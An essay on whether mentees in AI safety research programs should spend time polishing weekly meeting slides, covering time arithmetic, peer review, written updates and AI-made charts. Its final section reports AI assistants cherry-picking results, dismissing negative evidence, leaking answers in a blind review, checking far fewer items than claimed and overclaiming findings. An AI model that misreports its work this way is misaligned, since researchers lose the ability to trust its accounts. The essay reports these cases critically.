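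Chua's half-day is four times as long as the commenter's hour. The table shows how many listeners are needed for their combined time saved to equal the preparation time, if everyone's time is worth the same.

| Preparation | Minutes saved per listener | Listeners needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 | 12 |
| 4 hours | 5 | 48 |
| 4 hours | 15 | 16 |
| 4 hours | 60 | 4 |
| 16 hours | 60 | 16 |

If a newcomer spends half a day (four hours) preparing and saves the mentor 15 minutes, the mentor's time has to be worth 16 times the newcomer's for the time saved to make up for the time spent. A senior researcher's hour may well be worth several of a newcomer's, but 16 is a lot to assume.

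However, this calculation leaves out the mentor's advice, which is most of what the meeting is for. When clear slides save time in the meeting, the group usually spends it on more advice, and the value of advice depends on how much work it redirects. Suppose rough slides take an hour and good ones take four. The extra three hours a week add up to 36 hours over twelve weeks, or four and a half working days. Good slides would save more time than they took if, just once in the fellowship, they let the mentor stop a useless week of work that rough slides would have let through. That is plausible for a mentee whose first slides are as confusing as the guide's negative examples. It is less plausible for someone who already explains results clearly, and the commenter is probably right about that person.

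Chua gives a different reason for spending the time, that improving the slides helped him improve the experiments. He would notice that the error bars were large and he needed more samples, or that he had no control. This benefits the presenter, so it doesn't show that an hour of polishing is a good way to save the audience five minutes. But it meets the commenter's other requirement, that slides "should serve you, not the other way around".

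The defence also applies to only part of the half-day. A wide error bar is just as visible on an ugly chart, and a mentee can spot a missing control by listing the bars the chart should have. Choosing colours and enlarging plots won't reveal either problem. Chua doesn't say how much of the half-day goes to this kind of formatting.

A mentee could get most of the benefit by sketching the main chart early in the week, with empty bars for the conditions that haven't run yet. If the mentee sees from the sketch on Monday that a control is missing, they have three nights to run it before a Thursday meeting. If they notice on Wednesday, they have one night, and the run has to work the first time. If the mentor notices first, the result waits another week.

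Perez's advice on internal write-ups is closer to the commenter's view. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, he writes that it is probably fine not to spend too much time on them, and that the effort should depend on how many people will read them and how much context those readers have. By that rule, rough slides are enough for a one-to-one with a mentor who has followed the week's messages, but a group call with new collaborators deserves more care.

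### Trying the slides on a fellow mentee

When he was starting out, Chua had a friend review his slides. Chua and Hughes think this works especially well if the friend has the same mentor and can predict the mentor's questions. The friend points out anything confusing, such as an undefined term, and each point of confusion suggests where to add a slide.

Having a friend review the slides probably brings more benefit for the effort than any other habit in the guide. If four people spend five minutes of a meeting on an undefined term, they lose 20 minutes of combined time, more than a friend would need to read nine slides. Two mentees who review each other's slides also get practice at building a good mental model of what the mentor would say, which Perez considers the main thing to learn from a mentor. He also recommends that anyone working full-time on a project have at least one other meeting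 a week with collaborators, who could review the slides then.

The friend will become a less useful test of clarity over time. By week six, a friend who has seen every version of the sycophancy project knows what "biased prompt" means and no longer asks. Somebody from another stream would still ask, but would be worse at guessing what the mentor wants to see. It makes sense to use the friend with the same mentor most weeks and an outsider before presenting to new people.

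### Formats that work without a presenter

A mentee can also save time by presenting results in a document instead of slides. Perez accepts this format and often keeps such a document himself. He starts it while the experiments are running, adds plots, statistics and his own observations as results come in, and may tidy it for other readers, depending on how detailed it is.

Another researcher, who now hands most experiments to AI agents, writes up each experiment separately. Each write-up has one headline result and explains what the experiment involved, why the result is interesting and what its limitations are. It should be clear to somebody who knows the field but has never heard of the experiment, and to the researcher months later. A write-up like this would suit a co-mentor who joins every few weeks better than slides that need a presenter. But the mentor has to read it, and a mentor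 who has no time before the meeting would have to read it during the meeting.

A second commenter on Chua and Hughes's post recommended designing slides as management consultants do, so that people can understand them without the talk. Such slides also help during a presentation, since not everyone follows every word. Consultants also use a clear hierarchy of headings so that readers can skim, and put conclusions and action items before the details.

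Slides that make sense without a presenter need more words, which conflicts with Chua and Hughes's advice to keep text short. A full-sentence title and a line on the method would be a reasonable compromise. Putting conclusions first is riskier with a mentor than with a client. The commenter thought this order most efficient where trust is high, but part of a mentor's job is to doubt the conclusion, so the prompt and the error bars should stay on the main slide.

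Cutting too much is a risk in any format. A researcher who often comments on junior colleagues' drafts describes getting several paragraphs and five to ten figures with no apparent point. When asked what the point is, the colleagues give a clear and concise answer, and about half the time they had known it all along but hadn't written it down. The same researcher recommends removing decoration and unnecessary detail from figures, but warns that cutting too much can leave a figure with an assertion but no argument. If one sentence can summarise everything in the figure, the author has probably cut too much, or should just write the sentence.

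By that standard, a chart with two bars at 51.4% and 41.6% is barely worth a slide, because a title can give both numbers. It becomes useful once the mentee adds error bars, a control and the prompt. Averages also need care. Suppose the mentee tests four topics with equal numbers of questions, and training cuts sycophancy by 40 points on medicine and by nothing on the other three. The average drop is ten points, which matches none of the topics. A chart with a pair of bars for each topic would take the mentor a few seconds longer to read, but it would change the advice, since the obvious next step is to find out what is different about medicine.

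### One team's Thursdays

There is little evidence of how such advice works for people other than its authors. The most detailed account comes from a fellow who spent January to March 2026 in Turner and Cloud's stream at MATS. Every Thursday morning, the fellow and a teammate had just under an hour to present the week's experiments, discuss the results and plan the next week. They used Google Slides and largely followed published advice on research slides, but found some of the tips hard to carry out. Chua and Hughes recommend all the tips that the fellow calls easy and worthwhile: keeping one deck with the newest slides first, putting few things on each slide, and including an appendix of example prompts and training data.

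The fellow's version of the second habit was to "just use dozens of slides". Three dozen slides in 55 minutes would leave about a minute and a half for each, including discussion. This can work if the presenter passes over most of them quickly, but a mentor who questions every slide would run out of time. Dozens of slides make the agenda more important, because the mentor can't guess from the pace how much is left.

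The stream also spent about five of its twelve weeks exploring ideas before settling on a project, whereas most teams seem to take no more than two. Careful slides are less worthwhile in that phase because the team will abandon many of the ideas. A rough chart is enough to decide whether an idea is worth another day of work.

The fellow valued the precise feedback on Thursdays but found it "a little soul-crushing" to learn that a full day's work had been doomed from the start. Better slides could not have prevented this, because the mentors saw them only after the team had done the work. A list of next steps helps with experiments the mentee already has in mind on Thursday, but not with an idea that comes up on Friday, which the mentors may not hear about for six days.

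Perez's near-daily written updates address this delay. The most useful part of an update is the mentee's plan for what to do next, because readers can object before the work begins. If a mentee writes on Friday that they will next train on 20,000 variants of the same ten questions, anyone on the project can reply that ten questions are too few. If the reply comes that evening, the mentee loses a few hours. Perez encourages everyone on the project to read the updates and comment, so the mentee doesn't have to wait for him. If an update leaves out a detail he needs, he may not see the clarification for another 12 hours or more.

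If an update takes ten minutes, five a week take 50 minutes, about a fifth of Chua's half-day. For a mentee who doesn't have time for both, the updates are probably the better use of time, if somebody reads them. If nobody replies, Perez tells collaborators to book a call. He finds that most don't do this enough, and a fellow who had worked with him for several months agreed in a comment. More experienced collaborators can manage with the weekly meeting and occasional messages.

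Mentees can catch some flawed experiments on their own before running them. The MATS fellow mildly regretted not keeping a log of mistakes, because they repeated several setup errors and had to rerun work that was otherwise sound. Checking the log before each run would take a minute or two.

### Charts and analyses made by AI

AI assistants have made part of the preparation much faster since Chua timed it. The MATS fellow had Anthropic's Claude write the plotting code for a web page of interactive charts, then told it what to change. Later models need less supervision for this. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They dropped basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that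 step. A mentee starting today should need less than half a day to make the same slides.

Deciding what belongs on a chart is harder to delegate. When Hong and colleagues asked Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's style, it included too much information, while a human designer made a clean, simple chart. Chua and Hughes illustrate the same fault with their own slide of too many bar charts.

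Mistakes in interpretation are more serious, because a neat chart can hide them. The MATS fellow found that Claude cherry-picked results, overlooked fairly simple flaws in an experiment and dismissed negative evidence. In one example, a model scored 2 out of 4 on a test and Claude attributed the two failures to noise. The 95% Wilson interval for 2 out of 4 runs from 15% to 85%, so the result fits a model that usually fails about as well as one that usually succeeds. Claude should have run more questions. Another time, the fellow asked for a blind review, in which a second AI had to work out what behaviour a dataset showed. Claude gave the second AI a file with "sycophancy" in its name, which revealed the answer.

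The fellow was using Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken, but the problem remains. Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment, and it set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. If a model would answer 80% of the questions correctly with room to finish, losing 22% of its answers would lower its score to about 62%, and a chart of that score would look normal. The mentee can guard against this by printing the number of empty answers under the chart.

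Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, and the article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. These tests cover much more than preparing for a weekly meeting, so they are weak evidence about slides, but they suggest that a mentee should not yet present a model's account of an experiment without checking it.

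Checking also takes time. The researcher who delegates most experiments to agents spends more time reviewing their work than doing anything else. To speed this up, the researcher asks for reports that give the result first, then the method, then the interpretation, and for complex experiments also asks for a single short program that reproduces the main result. The researcher quickly checks exploratory results for major errors, and checks them more fully if later work comes to depend on them. A result that will decide the next week's experiments probably deserves the fuller check before the meeting.

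Delegation also weakens Chua's defence of the time he spent. He noticed wide error bars and missing controls because he made the slides himself, and a mentee who receives a finished chart may never look that closely. Some of the time saved on plotting should go into reading the models' answers. When the MATS fellow asked Claude to check every item, it often looked at fewer than 10%. If 6 of 150 answers contained the same error, a random check of 15 would miss all six about half the time. At 20 seconds each, the mentee could read all 150 in 50 minutes.
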